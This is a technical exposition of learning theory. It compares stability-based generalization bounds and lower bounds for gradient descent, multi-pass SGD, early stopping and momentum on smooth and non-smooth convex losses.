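The typical distance between the runs is now at most 2B√(βηT)/n, a bound that grows as √T rather than T.

It remains to convert distance into loss. Smoothness gives

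f(ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾, zᵢ) − f(ŵ, zᵢ) ≤ ‖∇f(ŵ, zᵢ)‖ · ‖ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ŵ‖ + (β/2)‖ŵ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ŵ‖².

Averaging, and using the self-bounding inequality once more, turns the replacement identity into

expected gap ≤ ε√(2βE[F_S(ŵ)]) + (β/2)ε².

This is an inequality of Lei and Ying. GD never increases the training loss, so the final loss is at most the average over the path, B²/(2ηT). In the product of ε with the square root, the horizon cancels and leaves 2βB²/n. The whole bound is

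E[F(ŵ)] ≤ B²/(2ηT) + 2βB²/n + 2β²B²ηT/n².

The first term is the remaining training loss, and the other two bound the gap. Ignoring β and B, the bound has order 1/(ηT) + 1/n + ηT/n², which is how Zhang and colleagues state it. The bound is smallest at ηT = n/(2β), where it equals 4βB²/n. With η = 1/β, this takes n/2 steps, and after n steps the bound has risen only to 4.5βB²/n.

The earlier example with 10,000 coordinate directions and equal coordinates of w* shows how loose the bounds are when n = 10,000 and βB² = 1. With η = 1/2, each GD step multiplies the error in a direction that appears k times in the training set by (1 − k/n), so after n steps the error has been multiplied by about exp(−k). The typical distance between the runs is 0.004, compared with a bound of 0.014, and the population risk is about 0.00002, compared with a bound of 0.00045. In this example, both the risk and the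 gap are of order 1/n, with constants about twenty times smaller than in the bounds.

### Where low loss and smoothness enter

The two arguments differ in how they treat the replaced example and in how they convert distance into loss.

| Part of the proof | With a Lipschitz constant | With training losses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared examples | Non-expansive step | Non-expansive step |
| Replaced example, growth per GD step | At most 2ηL/n | η/n times two gradient norms that shrink with the loss |
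| Distance after T steps | 2LηT/n | 2B√(βηT)/n |
| From distance to loss | Multiply by L | Multiply by √(2βF_S(ŵ)), then add (β/2) × distance² |
| Bound on the gap | 2L²ηT/n | 2βB²/n + 2β²B²ηT/n² |

Both proofs need smoothness to make the steps non-expansive, which it does regardless of how well the model fits. Only the proof of the fast rate also uses smoothness through the self-bounding inequality, which shows that the gradients are small when the losses are small.

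The argument uses low training loss in two places, along the path and at the final point, and both are needed to reach the fast rate. If we use the improved distance bound but still multiply by L at the end, the gap is at most 2LB√(βηT)/n. Balancing this against B²/(2ηT) gives a horizon of order n^(2/3) and an excess risk of order n^(−2/3). We get the same rate if we use the Lipschitz bound for the distance and the small gradient only at the end. At n = 10,000, ignoring constants, this is 0.002, between the slow rate of 0.01 and the fast rate of 0.0001.

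Lei and Ying also extend the argument to losses between smooth and merely Lipschitz, whose gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance moved, raised to the power α. The loss is smooth at α = 1 and may have kinks at α = 0. For α below 1, the steps are not quite non-expansive, because each can add a term of order η^(2/(1−α)) to the squared distance between the runs. The gradients also shrink more slowly as the loss falls. When F* = 0, SGD with suitably small steps reaches an excess risk of order n^(−(1+α)/2) after about n^(2/(1+α)) steps. This rate changes gradually from 1/n to 1/√n as the loss becomes less smooth. At α = 1/2 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the excess risk is 0.001 after about 215,000 steps.

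### Multi-pass SGD

Lei and Ying proved the fast rate for SGD two years before the result for GD, and they describe theirs as the first for SGD based on stability.

In SGD with random draws, the replaced example has no effect until SGD draws it, and then it has the full effect of a step of size η. The proof follows the expected squared distance between the runs. At a draw of example i, the squared distance becomes the square of a sum, and the cross term needs care. Lei and Ying use the inequality (a + b)² ≤ (1 + p)a² + (1 + 1/p)b² with p = n/T. Since a draw of example i has probability 1/n, the old squared distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/T per step, which compounds to at most e ≈ 2.72 over the run. The result is

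ε² ≤ (8eβη²/n)(1 + T/n) Σ_t E[F_S(w_t)].

In the realizable case the sum is again at most B²/(2η), because w* fits every example that SGD might draw. Applying the same conversion from distance to loss to the average iterate gives a risk of at most about 16βB²/n for η = 1/β and T = n. Taking ten times as many steps at a tenth of the step size covers the same horizon and lowers the constant to about 10, while keeping the original step size raises it to about 63. The theorem covers repeated passes, but the total horizon has to stay of order n to keep the fast rate. Whether the algorithm itself needs this restriction, or only the proof does, is a separate question.

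Because the refined bound depends on the training losses, training is more stable if it starts from a good model or reaches low loss quickly. Lei and Ying summarize this as optimization helping generalization. Hardt and colleagues had stressed short training times, but under the refined bound, the loss during those steps also matters.

### When the best risk is not zero

With noisy labels, the training losses along the path level off at a positive value, and every further step can push the two runs apart by a similar amount. For a step size of at most 1/(2β), the one-pass calculation, applied to F_S, gives

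η Σ_t F_S(w_t) ≤ B² + 2ηT·F_S(w*).

The expected value of F_S(w*) is F*. Substituting this into the two parts of the stability argument gives

expected gap ≤ (2√2·β/n + 4β²ηT/n²)(B² + 2ηT·F*).

The excess risk is at most this gap plus B²/(2ηT). When ηT is at most of order n/β, the bound is of order B²/(ηT) + βB²/n + βηT·F*/n. The F* term grows with ηT, so GD should stop earlier when there is more noise. Stopping at ηT of order B√(n/(βF*)), or at n/β if that is smaller, gives the optimistic rate βB²/n + √(βB²F*/n). GD can therefore match the order of the one-pass guarantee without reducing its step size, if it stops at this time.

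Nikolakakis and colleagues compare the path with the minimizer of the training loss instead of with w*, so their bound contains the expected minimum training loss ε_c and the expected squared distance D² to that minimizer. With η = 1/(2β) and T = √n steps, their excess risk bound is

(8ε_c + 3βD²)/√n,

up to terms of order 1/n. After T = n steps it contains the term 24ε_c, which does not shrink as n grows. If ε_c = 0.01, that term alone is 0.24. At n = 10,000 and T = √n, the corresponding term is only 0.0008. This theorem therefore justifies running GD for n steps only if the minimum training loss is nearly zero.

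### What GD costs

Nikolakakis and colleagues present their results as an advantage for GD. They report that GD matches the excess risk of SGD with quadratically fewer iterations, because it reaches the 1/√n rate after √n steps, while Lei and Ying's theorem for SGD requires n steps. But each GD step costs as much as n steps of SGD. For n = 10,000 the costs are:

| Method | Steps | Single-example gradients | Rate of excess risk |
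|---|---|---|---|
| GD with noise | √n = 100 | 1,000,000 | 1/√n |
| GD, realizable | n = 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 1/n |
| One-pass SGD | n = 10,000 | 10,000 | 1/√n with noise, 1/n if realizable |

GD therefore needs 100 times as many gradients as SGD for the slow rate and 10,000 times as many for the fast one. Hardt and colleagues had already compared the two methods for the slow rate, with GD needing n^1.5 gradients and SGD needing n. Nikolakakis and colleagues concede in a footnote that SGD needs less computation, but add that a GD step can run in parallel. This helps if the hardware can process all the examples at once, since GD's 100 sequential steps for the slow rate may then take less time than SGD's 10,000.

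In the comparison for the slow rate, GD takes fewer steps than SGD, but its training horizon (the number of steps times the step size) is of the same order. SGD takes n steps of order 1/√n and GD takes √n steps of constant size, so both horizons are of order √n. GD can take larger steps because it averages over all the examples and so avoids the noise of random draws.

GD has no advantage in the constants either. The next table compares it with one-pass SGD for βB² = 1 and n = 10,000. GD uses steps of size 1/(2β), and the number of steps is chosen to minimize the bound derived above for noisy problems. One-pass SGD uses its best step size.

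| F* | GD steps | GD gradients | Excess risk bound, GD | Excess risk bound, one-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,100 | 71 million | 0.00057 | 0.00020 |
| 0.0001 | 4,000 | 40 million | 0.00076 | 0.00027 |
| 0.01 | 570 | 5.7 million | 0.0037 | 0.0015 |
| 1 | 59 | 590,000 | 0.034 | 0.014 |

One-pass SGD computes 10,000 gradients, and its bound is two to three times smaller than GD's in every row. (In the first row, the sharper calculation for the realizable case lowers the GD bound to 0.0004.) These are all upper bounds, so the table does not prove that SGD predicts better, but someone who wants the best guarantee for a given data set has no reason to prefer GD.

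Nikolakakis and colleagues also claim that GD has a smaller generalization gap than SGD. With η = 1/√T and T ≤ n, their bound on the gap is of order √T/n, compared with 1/√n from Lei and Ying's theorem for SGD. Part of the difference comes from measuring stability by squared distance. With n = 10,000 and T = 100, SGD draws a given example in about 1% of runs, and in those runs replacing the example changes the output by a full step. GD always uses the example, but gives it a weight of 1/10,000 in each of its 100 steps. If the gradients have similar sizes, the expected distance between the two outputs is about the same for both algorithms, but the expected squared distance is 100 times larger for SGD. The Lipschitz argument uses the expected distance and gives the same bound for both.

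A smaller upper bound on the gap is therefore weak evidence that GD generalizes better, and a smaller gap would not by itself mean a lower population risk. The theorems better support Nikolakakis and colleagues' more modest conclusion that random sampling is not necessary for good generalization when the losses are smooth. They cite experiments in which neural networks trained with full-batch GD generalized about as well as those trained with SGD.

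## How long training can run before the guarantee fails

The stability bounds on the generalization gap grow with the training horizon ηT. These upper bounds can be loose, so proving that longer training hurts requires a lower bound, which comes from a problem where the algorithm does about as badly as the upper bound allows. Zhang and colleagues prove lower bounds for GD and SGD on smooth convex losses, showing that long training can overfit when no parameter vector fits every example. In realizable problems, the upper and lower bounds agree only up to a horizon of order n.

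### Overfitting with one parameter

The noisy example has a single parameter w, and z is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

f(w, z) = w²/(2ηT) + zw.

The linear terms cancel on average, so the population risk is w²/(2ηT), which is minimized at w = 0. Adding the constant ηT/2 turns the loss into (w + ηTz)²/(2ηT), a form of least squares. The loss is minimized at w = ηT for half of all examples and at w = −ηT for the other half.

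Suppose GD starts at w = 0, which is already the best solution. The two kinds of example are rarely balanced in the training set, and their average z̄ is typically about 1/√n in size. Each step is

w ← (1 − 1/T)w − ηz̄,

and after T steps, when T is large,

w ≈ −(1 − 1/e)ηT·z̄ ≈ −0.63·ηT·z̄.

GD is therefore about 0.63·ηT/√n from the best solution, and its expected excess risk is about 0.2·ηT/n. The stability bound for noisy problems gives about 2.8·ηT/n, since B = 0, β = 1/(ηT), and F* = ηT/2 after adding the constant that makes the losses non-negative. The bound is too large by a factor of 14, but it scales correctly with ηT and n.

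SGD with random draws has the same average drift. The randomness adds about 0.22η to the excess risk, so SGD also needs a small step size.

Earlier lower bounds concerned stability rather than risk. *Minibatch and Local SGD* (2023) cites a result that, for smooth, convex and Lipschitz losses, uniform stability can be no better than order ηT/n. But an unstable algorithm can still have low risk if the changes in its output barely affect the loss on new examples. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound avoids this problem because it applies to the excess risk itself.

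The same example also shows the cost of stopping too early. If GD starts at distance B from the best solution, about 1/e of that distance remains after T steps, and the expected excess risk is about

0.068·B²/(ηT) + 0.2·ηT/n.

The first term falls with more training and the second rises. Their sum is smallest at a horizon of ηT ≈ 0.58·B√n, where it equals 0.23·B/√n. For n = 10,000 and B = 1, the minimum is an excess risk of 0.0023 at a horizon of 58. Someone who has to choose the horizon without knowing the problem can't guarantee a rate better than 1/√n, because for every horizon there is a problem whose excess risk is at least of that order.

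### The example changes with the horizon

The loss is defined in terms of the horizon, so a longer horizon means a different problem. The theorem shows that for every ηT there is a problem where GD has excess risk of order ηT/n, but not that the excess risk on a single problem keeps growing at that rate.

To see the difference, fix the loss as w²/(2H) + zw and vary only the training time. GD then approaches the minimizer of the training loss, −Hz̄, and the expected excess risk levels off at H/(2n). For n = 10,000 and GD started at w = 0, the expected excess risks are:

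| Loss | ηT = 100 | ηT = 10,000 | Training without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 100 | 0.0020 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| H = 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Zhang and colleagues' lower bound corresponds to the entries 0.0020 and 0.20, in different rows. In the problem with H = 100, training 100 times longer only raises the excess risk from 0.0020 to 0.0050, where it stops rising. In the problem with H = 10,000, the same change multiplies it by about 4,000. The second loss is much flatter, so its training minimizer is 100 times further away and GD takes much longer to reach it.

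On some fixed problems, the population risk does grow without limit as GD runs. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) studies data whose labels are random, with probabilities given by a logistic model. With enough parameters, some w classifies every training example correctly, and scaling this w up always lowers the training loss. The norm of w therefore grows forever under GD, while its direction converges. On a new example that w misclassifies, the logistic loss grows in proportion to the norm. The paper proves that the population risk goes to infinity if GD never stops, but that with suitable early stopping the excess risk goes to zero as n grows. The risk grows slowly, because the norm grows only like the logarithm of the training time.

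### An objection about large parameters

Burla and Livni object that the one-dimensional example depends on unconstrained parameters. Overfitting becomes serious only once the norm of w reaches order √n, at which point the losses can become arbitrarily large. In their view, the example shows that learning without constraints is ill-posed, rather than a real weakness of GD.

The objection is correct about the norm. The excess risk is constant only when ηT is of order n, and |w| is then of order √n. Suppose GD projects w back onto the interval from −1 to 1 after every step. Since the population risk is w²/(2ηT), it can't exceed 1/(2ηT) on this interval. At n = 10,000 and ηT = 10,000, the projection reduces the excess risk from 0.20 to at most 0.00005. Projected GD does worst when ηT is around 160, where its excess risk is at most about 0.003.

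The large losses, however, are not essential. Let x be one of n coordinate directions, chosen at random, let y be +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, and use the squared loss. Then β = 2, F* = 1 and the best solution is w = 0. Starting from w = 0, GD moves each coordinate toward the average label seen in that direction, so its predictions lie between −1 and 1 and no loss exceeds 4. With n = 10,000, the expected excess risk still rises from 0.0004 at ηT = 100 to 0.39 at ηT = 10,000, where the norm of w is about 62, close to the 63 in the one-dimensional example.

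These problems can still be learned. The best solution is at the starting point, and GD finds parameters with low risk if it stops early. Learning is ill-posed only if the best solution may be as far as √n from the starting point. Projecting onto the unit ball uses the knowledge that the solution is nearby. Without projection, GD has to use that knowledge by stopping early. GD usually runs without projection in practice, and the stability theorems do not require it, so the lower bound is relevant to both the practice and the theorems.

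The objection does limit what the example implies for GD on a bounded set. Burla and Livni prove that projected GD can overfit too, but their constructions have kinks, and they note that their lower bounds do not apply to smooth losses. How quickly projected GD can overfit on smooth losses is still open.

### Realizable problems up to a horizon of order n

In the realizable case, the stability argument bounds the expected risk of GD by

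B²/(2ηT) + 2βB²/n + 2β²B²ηT/n².

Up to ηT = n/β, the last term is no larger than the second, so the bound is of order B²/(ηT) + βB²/n. Zhang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound with quadratic losses. Two coordinates, u and v, are enough to show the idea. Let the loss be

f = u²/(2ηT) + (β/2)·z·v²,

where z is 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Every example has zero loss at u = v = 0. GD starts at u = v = b, a point chosen before the data are drawn, so that B² = 2b².

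The curvature along u is so small that after T steps of GD, u is still about b/e, which contributes about 0.034·B²/(ηT) to the risk. The curvature along v can be large, but most examples don't involve v. With probability about 37%, none of the n training examples involves v, and v stays at b for any number of steps. This contributes at least 0.09·βB²/n to the expected risk.

No other algorithm can avoid the 1/n term either. If the best value of v is b or −b with equal probability, an algorithm whose training examples don't involve v can only guess, and its expected squared error in v is at least b². The fast rate is therefore the best possible in this class of problems, even with unlimited computation.

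The next table compares the two bounds for β = B = 1 and n = 10,000.

| Horizon ηT | Upper bound on the risk | Risk in the two-coordinate problem, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0052 | 0.00035 |
| 1,000 | 0.00072 | 0.000043 |
| 10,000 | 0.00045 | 0.000013 |
| 100,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0000095 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.0000092 |

In the first three rows, the upper bound is 15 to 36 times the lower bound, and this gap comes only from the constants. After that, the upper bound grows in proportion to ηT while the lower bound levels off, and in the last row the ratio is more than 2,000. More recent upper bounds grow in the same way. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) rederives the 1/n rate for SGD with explicit constants, and its bound still contains a term of order ηT/n². In the setting of the table with a step size of 1/(2β), this bound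 is 0.007 after n steps and 0.32 after 100n steps, compared with the limit of 0.5 that smoothness alone places on the risk.

### The long-training conjecture

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the upper bound is loose and that the risk of GD stays of order 1/n for horizons beyond n. The abstract of the 2025 version confusingly gives the condition ηT = O(n) for both short and long training, although long training must mean a horizon of at least order n. It also describes the gap between the bounds as indicating that longer training hurts. A gap between two bounds can't show this, and the conjecture would imply that longer training does no serious harm.

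The evidence consists of two special cases, one-dimensional problems and linear regression. In one dimension, a GD step follows the negative gradient of the training loss, which never points away from the common minimizer w*. Smoothness limits the size of the gradient to β times the distance to w*, so GD can't overshoot if η is at most 1/β. GD therefore moves steadily toward w* on every training set. The population risk is convex with its minimum at w*, so it never rises along the way. This means the upper bound of 4βB²/n at ηT = n/(2β) also holds for all longer horizons.

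The same argument covers the smooth missing-coordinates problem, whose loss is ½Σᵢ αᵢwᵢ², because each coordinate evolves separately. Uniform convergence fails there, but GD from a fixed starting point never increases the risk, however long it trains.

For linear regression, the evidence comes from a refined uniform convergence theorem for linear prediction. In a realizable problem, GD never moves further from w*, so it stays in a ball whose size does not depend on the horizon. The theorem bounds the risk of every point in this ball that has low training loss. The resulting risk bound is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, for all horizons of at least order n.

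Both special cases exclude the problems where the guarantee is most likely to fail. In one dimension, GD has no other directions to drift in, and linear regression still has a form of uniform convergence. With several dimensions and more general losses, a step toward w* can increase the population risk, but it is hard to construct a smooth problem in which GD keeps taking such steps. Schliserman and colleagues explain that earlier lower bounds used the kinks of non-smooth losses to steer the algorithm, and smooth losses have no kinks. Their own smooth constructions steer sharpness-aware methods through the choice of nearby points, which plain GD does not make.

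No published proof or refutation of the conjecture appears to exist as of December 2026. But a direct calculation shows that it can't hold for unlimited horizons. Take the smooth missing-coordinates problem with d = 2ⁿ coordinates and fair random bits αᵢ, and add one more coordinate w₀ with a weak link to the others:

f(w, α) = ½ Σᵢ αᵢwᵢ² + (w₀ − Σᵢ (1 − αᵢ)wᵢ)² / (2(d + 1)).

This loss is convex, non-negative and 1-smooth, and it is zero at w = 0 for every α. GD starts at w₀ = 1 with all other coordinates at zero, so B = 1. The population risk there is 1/(2(d + 1)), which is practically zero.

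Suppose that αⱼ = 0 in every training example for exactly one coordinate j. Zero training loss then requires wⱼ to equal w₀ and every other wᵢ to be zero. On a quadratic training loss, GD converges to the minimizer nearest its starting point, which here has w₀ = wⱼ = 1/2. Half of all new examples have αⱼ = 1 and penalize wⱼ, so the population risk is at least 1/16. If this happens for h coordinates, the same calculation gives a risk of at least h/(4(h + 1)²). Averaged over training sets, the risk at GD's limit is at least about 0.037 for any large n. At ηT = n, the stability bound guarantees a risk of at most 4.5/n in the same problem.

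GD takes an extremely long time to reach this limit. The training loss starts at 1/(2(d + 1)) and never rises, so the gradient norm never exceeds 1/√(d + 1), by the self-bounding inequality. With one hidden coordinate, GD has to travel a distance of 0.71, which requires a horizon of at least about 0.7·2^(n/2), or 8 × 10¹⁴ for n = 100. All the damage happens while the training loss is below 2⁻ⁿ, which is far too small for anyone to try to reduce further in practice.

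If the bits equal 1 less often, a coordinate can stay hidden in a much lower dimension. When each bit equals 1 with probability log(d)/n, the expected limiting risk is about 0.07·log(d)/n. For d = n = 10,000 this is 0.00007, so even unlimited training does little harm here. A weaker conjecture, that the risk stays of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors for horizons such as n² or n³, is therefore still plausible. The known upper bound is useless at those horizons because it exceeds the limit of βB²/2 once ηT passes about n²/(4β).

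### What early stopping is for

With noisy labels, early stopping prevents GD from fitting the noise in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, much as adding a penalty (λ/2)w² with λ = 1/(ηT) would. In the one-dimensional problem with H = 10,000, GD stopped at ηT = 100 is at −99.5·z̄, and the minimizer of the training loss with a penalty of λ = 0.01 is at −99.0·z̄. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) proves a more general version for common generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. In these models, early-stopped GD has risk bounds comparable to those for an explicit penalty on the squared norm, even if the model is misspecified.

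The stopping time that gives the optimistic rate depends on B and F*, which are usually unknown. If the training loss is strongly curved in every direction, as in the problem with H = 100, the exact time hardly matters.

In realizable problems, stopping too early is the bigger risk. A horizon of ηT = √n, which is about right for noisy labels, gives an upper bound of 0.0052 in the table above, more than ten times the bound at ηT = n. The guarantee weakens beyond a horizon of n/β, but no known example shows the risk rising much above order 1/n except after extremely long training. For losses with kinks, training may have to stop much sooner. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) proves that SGD with the standard step size can have constant excess risk after two passes.

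## Where the stability argument breaks

The stability proofs compare two runs and require every step on a shared example to be non-expansive, meaning that it never moves the runs further apart. Gradient steps on β-smooth convex losses meet this requirement when the step size η is at most 2/β. The requirement can fail if the loss has kinks or isn't convex, or if the update rule is changed.

### What a kink does to two nearby runs

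Suppose two runs of gradient descent on the one-dimensional absolute loss |w| are at 0.001 and −0.001, where the slopes are +1 and −1. With a step size of 0.1, the runs move to −0.099 and 0.099, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198. With the smooth loss w²/2, the same step size would shrink the distance to 0.0018.

In one dimension, this effect can't push the runs further apart than 2η. In higher dimensions, each step can separate them in a new direction. Bassily and colleagues bound the total growth for convex L-Lipschitz losses. Let v and w be the two runs, δ_t their distance, and Δ the difference between their subgradients. If both runs use the same loss, then

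δ_{t+1}² = δ_t² − 2η⟨Δ, v − w⟩ + η²‖Δ‖² ≤ δ_t² + 4L²η².

Convexity makes the inner product non-negative, and Δ has norm at most 2L. For smooth losses the inner product is also large enough to cancel the last term, but with a kink it can be zero. After T steps the distance is therefore at most 2Lη√T, plus up to 4LηT/n in GD from the replaced example. The bound on the generalization gap becomes

4L²(η√T + ηT/n).

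The next table gives the two terms of this bound and the optimization error for n = 10,000 and B = L = 1, without constants.

| Steps T | Step size η | η√T | ηT/n | Optimization error 1/(ηT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| n | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| n² | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first row uses the standard step size 1/√n, and its guarantee is vacuous. Bassily and colleagues recover the 1/√n rate by taking n² steps, each much smaller. Their bound gives this rate only if ηT is at least of order √n and η√T is at most of order 1/√n, which together require T to be at least of order n². For n = 10,000, multi-pass SGD has to go through the data 10,000 times and GD needs 10¹² single-example gradients, while one-pass SGD reaches the same rate with 10,000.

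### From instability to overfitting

Bassily and colleagues also prove that GD can be as unstable as the bound allows. In a simplified version of their example, most training examples have the loss max{0, w₁, …, w_d}, and one has a tiny linear loss that falls as the coordinates increase. GD stays at the origin if the linear example is left out, but including it makes every coordinate slightly positive after the first step. The maximum then has slope 1 along one of these coordinates, so GD takes a step of size η down that coordinate and repeats this with the others, one at a time. After T steps the two runs are about η√T apart, provided the dimension is at least the smaller of T and 1/η².

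This instability is harmless by itself, because both runs end at points with low population risk. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, combine it with the missing-coordinates problem, where bad minimizers exist but GD never moves toward them. In their simplified construction, each example is a list z of fair random bits, and its loss is

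f(w, z) = Σₖ zₖwₖ² + γ⟨v_z, w⟩ + max{0, w₁, …, w_d}.

Here γ is tiny, and the kth entry of the vector v_z is −1 if zₖ = 0 and n if zₖ = 1. If even one training example has zₖ = 1, the average of the kth entry over the training set is positive. The average is negative only for hidden coordinates, where every training example has zₖ = 0.

The first GD step from the origin follows this average. It makes the hidden coordinates slightly positive and all the others slightly negative, so w contains a record of the training set. The maximum then moves GD a distance η down one hidden coordinate after another. Half of all new examples penalize each move, but no training example does. After T steps the population risk is about η²T/2, which is 1/2 for η = 1/√T. A more careful construction raises the excess risk to order η√T, matching the stability bound.

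Because the steering term has a kink, a tiny displacement can produce a full-size step. If the term were β-smooth with its minimum at the origin, its gradient norm after the first step would be at most β times that displacement.

In this class of problems, GD therefore needs about 1/ε⁴ steps to guarantee an excess risk of ε, while SGD needs about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 100 million steps compared with 10,000. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² does not remove the difference. The exact minimizer of the penalized training loss generalizes, but to reach an excess risk of ε, GD may have to bring the penalized loss within order ε² of its minimum. This again takes about 1/ε⁴ steps.

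### Reducing the dimension

Amir and colleagues need T hidden coordinates, and hence a dimension exponential in n. Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, replace the missing coordinates by Feldman's nearly perpendicular directions, which reduces the dimension to order n². Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduces it to order n. Livni's lower bound on the excess risk is a constant times

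min{d/n, 1} · min{η√T, 1},

as long as T is at most of order d³.

Earlier constructions used each coordinate for only one step, so d coordinates could steer GD for only d steps. Livni's steering term also has kinks where two coordinates are equal. At such a point GD raises one coordinate by η and lowers its neighbour by η, and over many steps the coordinates build up into a staircase. Building the staircase takes T ≈ d³ steps and raises the coordinates by about ηd on average, so GD ends up a distance of order ηd^1.5, or η√T, from the origin.

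With the common step size of 1/√T and T at most of order n^1.5, the worst-case excess risk of GD is of order d/n + 1/√n. This matches, up to logarithms, the upper bound of Carmon and colleagues for the worst minimizer of the training loss. For losses with kinks, GD tuned in this way therefore has no better worst-case guarantee than an arbitrary minimizer. The lower bound establishes the scaling, but its constant for 4-Lipschitz losses is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds 1/√n only when n is above about 2 × 10¹⁰.

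### The second pass of SGD

One-pass SGD escapes these constructions because its iterates can't contain a record of examples it has not yet used. By the end of the first pass they can contain a record of the whole training set, and the second pass can follow it to a bad point. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* proves that, from the end of the second pass on, the worst-case excess risk is of order

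1/(ηT) + η√T,

up to a maximum of order 1. The lower bound holds in a dimension of order n and for any order of the examples, so reshuffling between passes does not help. If SGD draws its examples at random instead, the same bounds apply after about n log n steps.

With n = 10,000 and a step size of 0.01, the excess risk is of order 0.01 after one pass but can be of order 1 after two. Choosing the best step size for two passes only lowers the two-pass risk to about 0.17, ignoring constants. Returning to order 0.01 takes about n passes. For smooth losses with L = 1, the stability bound on the generalization gap after two passes at the original step size is 0.04.

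### Small steps and long training

In the bounds so far, GD can avoid the η√T term by taking very small steps. Burla and Livni prove that long training can still overfit even with small steps. They start from the problem in dimension 6n whose only minimizer of the training loss overfits.

To make the bad minimizer unique, the loss has to favor a direction that depends on the training set. Adding random linear terms to Feldman's losses can't do this, because linear terms converge uniformly, so their average is almost the same for every large training set. Burla and Livni instead split w into a message part and a code part. Each example's loss is lower when the message part points in that example's direction, so near the minimum the message part identifies the training set. The loss also includes a maximum over all possible training sets. The entry for each set measures how well the message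 matches that set and includes a tiny reward for moving the code part toward a codeword that is bad for it. The actual training set matches the message best, so only its reward is active. The code part then moves to a codeword that is penalized on no training example but on at least half of all new examples.

In this problem, with probability at least 1/2, every w whose training loss is within order n^(−1.5) of the minimum (10⁻⁶ at n = 10,000, ignoring constants) has constant excess risk. For the same n, any problem with convex Lipschitz losses on the unit ball has some w within about 0.01 of the minimum that does generalize, such as the minimizer of a suitably penalized loss. These results count against one proposed explanation of generalization, that a typical solution that fits the data predicts well, because one-pass SGD learns here even though every solution that fits closely enough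 predicts badly.

GD eventually fits this closely too. Burla and Livni prove that when ηT is above √n, GD's excess risk can be of order √(ηT/n^1.5), even with projection onto the unit ball. The next table compares this rate with the ηT/n term of the upper bound at n = 10,000, ignoring constants and assuming steps so small that η√T is negligible.

| Horizon ηT | Lower bound on the worst excess risk | Stability bound ηT/n |
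|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 |

The upper and lower bounds agree at a horizon of ηT = √n but differ at longer horizons, so it is unclear how fast generalization worsens between √n and n. But the lower bound rules out a good guarantee at ηT = n, the horizon at which GD reaches the fast rate on smooth realizable problems. Previous lower bounds for GD with such small steps required a training time exponential in n.

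### One-pass SGD that does worse on its training data

In the examples above, a large generalization gap comes with high population risk. But Koren and colleagues describe "benign underfitting", in which one-pass SGD has low population risk despite a high training loss.

A simplified construction shows how this can happen. Use the missing-coordinates loss √(Σₖ zₖwₖ²), but let each bit zₖ equal 1 with probability only 1/n². In a high enough dimension, there is always some coordinate where every example so far has a 1. Suppose a steering term moves SGD by η along a new such coordinate at each step, which is possible because w can contain a record of past examples. The loss on example i then includes all n − i coordinates that SGD adds after using it, so its final value is at least η√(n − i). With η = 1/√n, the training loss averages about 2/3. A new example rarely has a 1 in any of these coordinates,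 and its expected loss is at most 1/n. The best solution, w = 0, has zero loss on every example.

Schliserman, Sherman and Koren reduced the required dimension from exponential in n to order n². *Rapid Overfitting* reduces it to order n, up to logarithmic factors, and proves a generalization gap of order η√n after one pass.

The gap is too large for stability or uniform convergence to explain why SGD learns here, but the one-pass argument can explain it. From the end of the second pass onward, the stability bound is tight in the worst case.

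### Momentum and acceleration

Smooth convex losses do not guarantee stability if the algorithm changes the gradient step. With momentum, each step also repeats part of the previous movement. In Polyak's version, the algorithm keeps a running sum m of past gradients:

m ← μm + g,  w ← w − ηm,

where g is the current gradient and μ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that two runs reach a flat region while moving at different velocities. Plain GD would stop there, leaving their distance unchanged, but with momentum they continue to drift apart. If μ stays at 0.9, the remaining drift is at most nine times the difference between their last steps. Nesterov's accelerated method, which takes a gradient step and then moves further in the direction of recent progress, often uses a momentum of (t − 1)/(t + 2) at step t. This approaches 1, so old differences persist for longer and longer.

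*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* reviews earlier results on accelerated full-batch GD. For convex quadratic losses, Chen, Jin and Yu (2018) bounded its uniform stability by order ηt²/n after t steps. Its optimization error is of order 1/(ηt²), so balancing the two terms still gives an excess risk of order 1/√n. With constant η, this takes only about n^(1/4) steps, which at n = 10,000 is 10 steps instead of the 100 needed by plain GD. Chen, Jin and Yu conjectured that the stability bound extends to all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren refuted this in 2021 with a convex, Lipschitz and smooth problem on which the difference in loss between two runs grows at least exponentially with the number of steps.

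Hardt and colleagues had suggested that momentum might speed up training but harm generalization. For SGD with constant momentum, the 2026 paper finds that the harm is limited. If the losses are smooth, convex and non-negative and the steps are small enough, momentum increases the bound on the average distance between runs by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − μ)^1.5. At μ = 0.9, this is about 32, and the theorem allows step sizes up to about 0.0025/β for Polyak's version.

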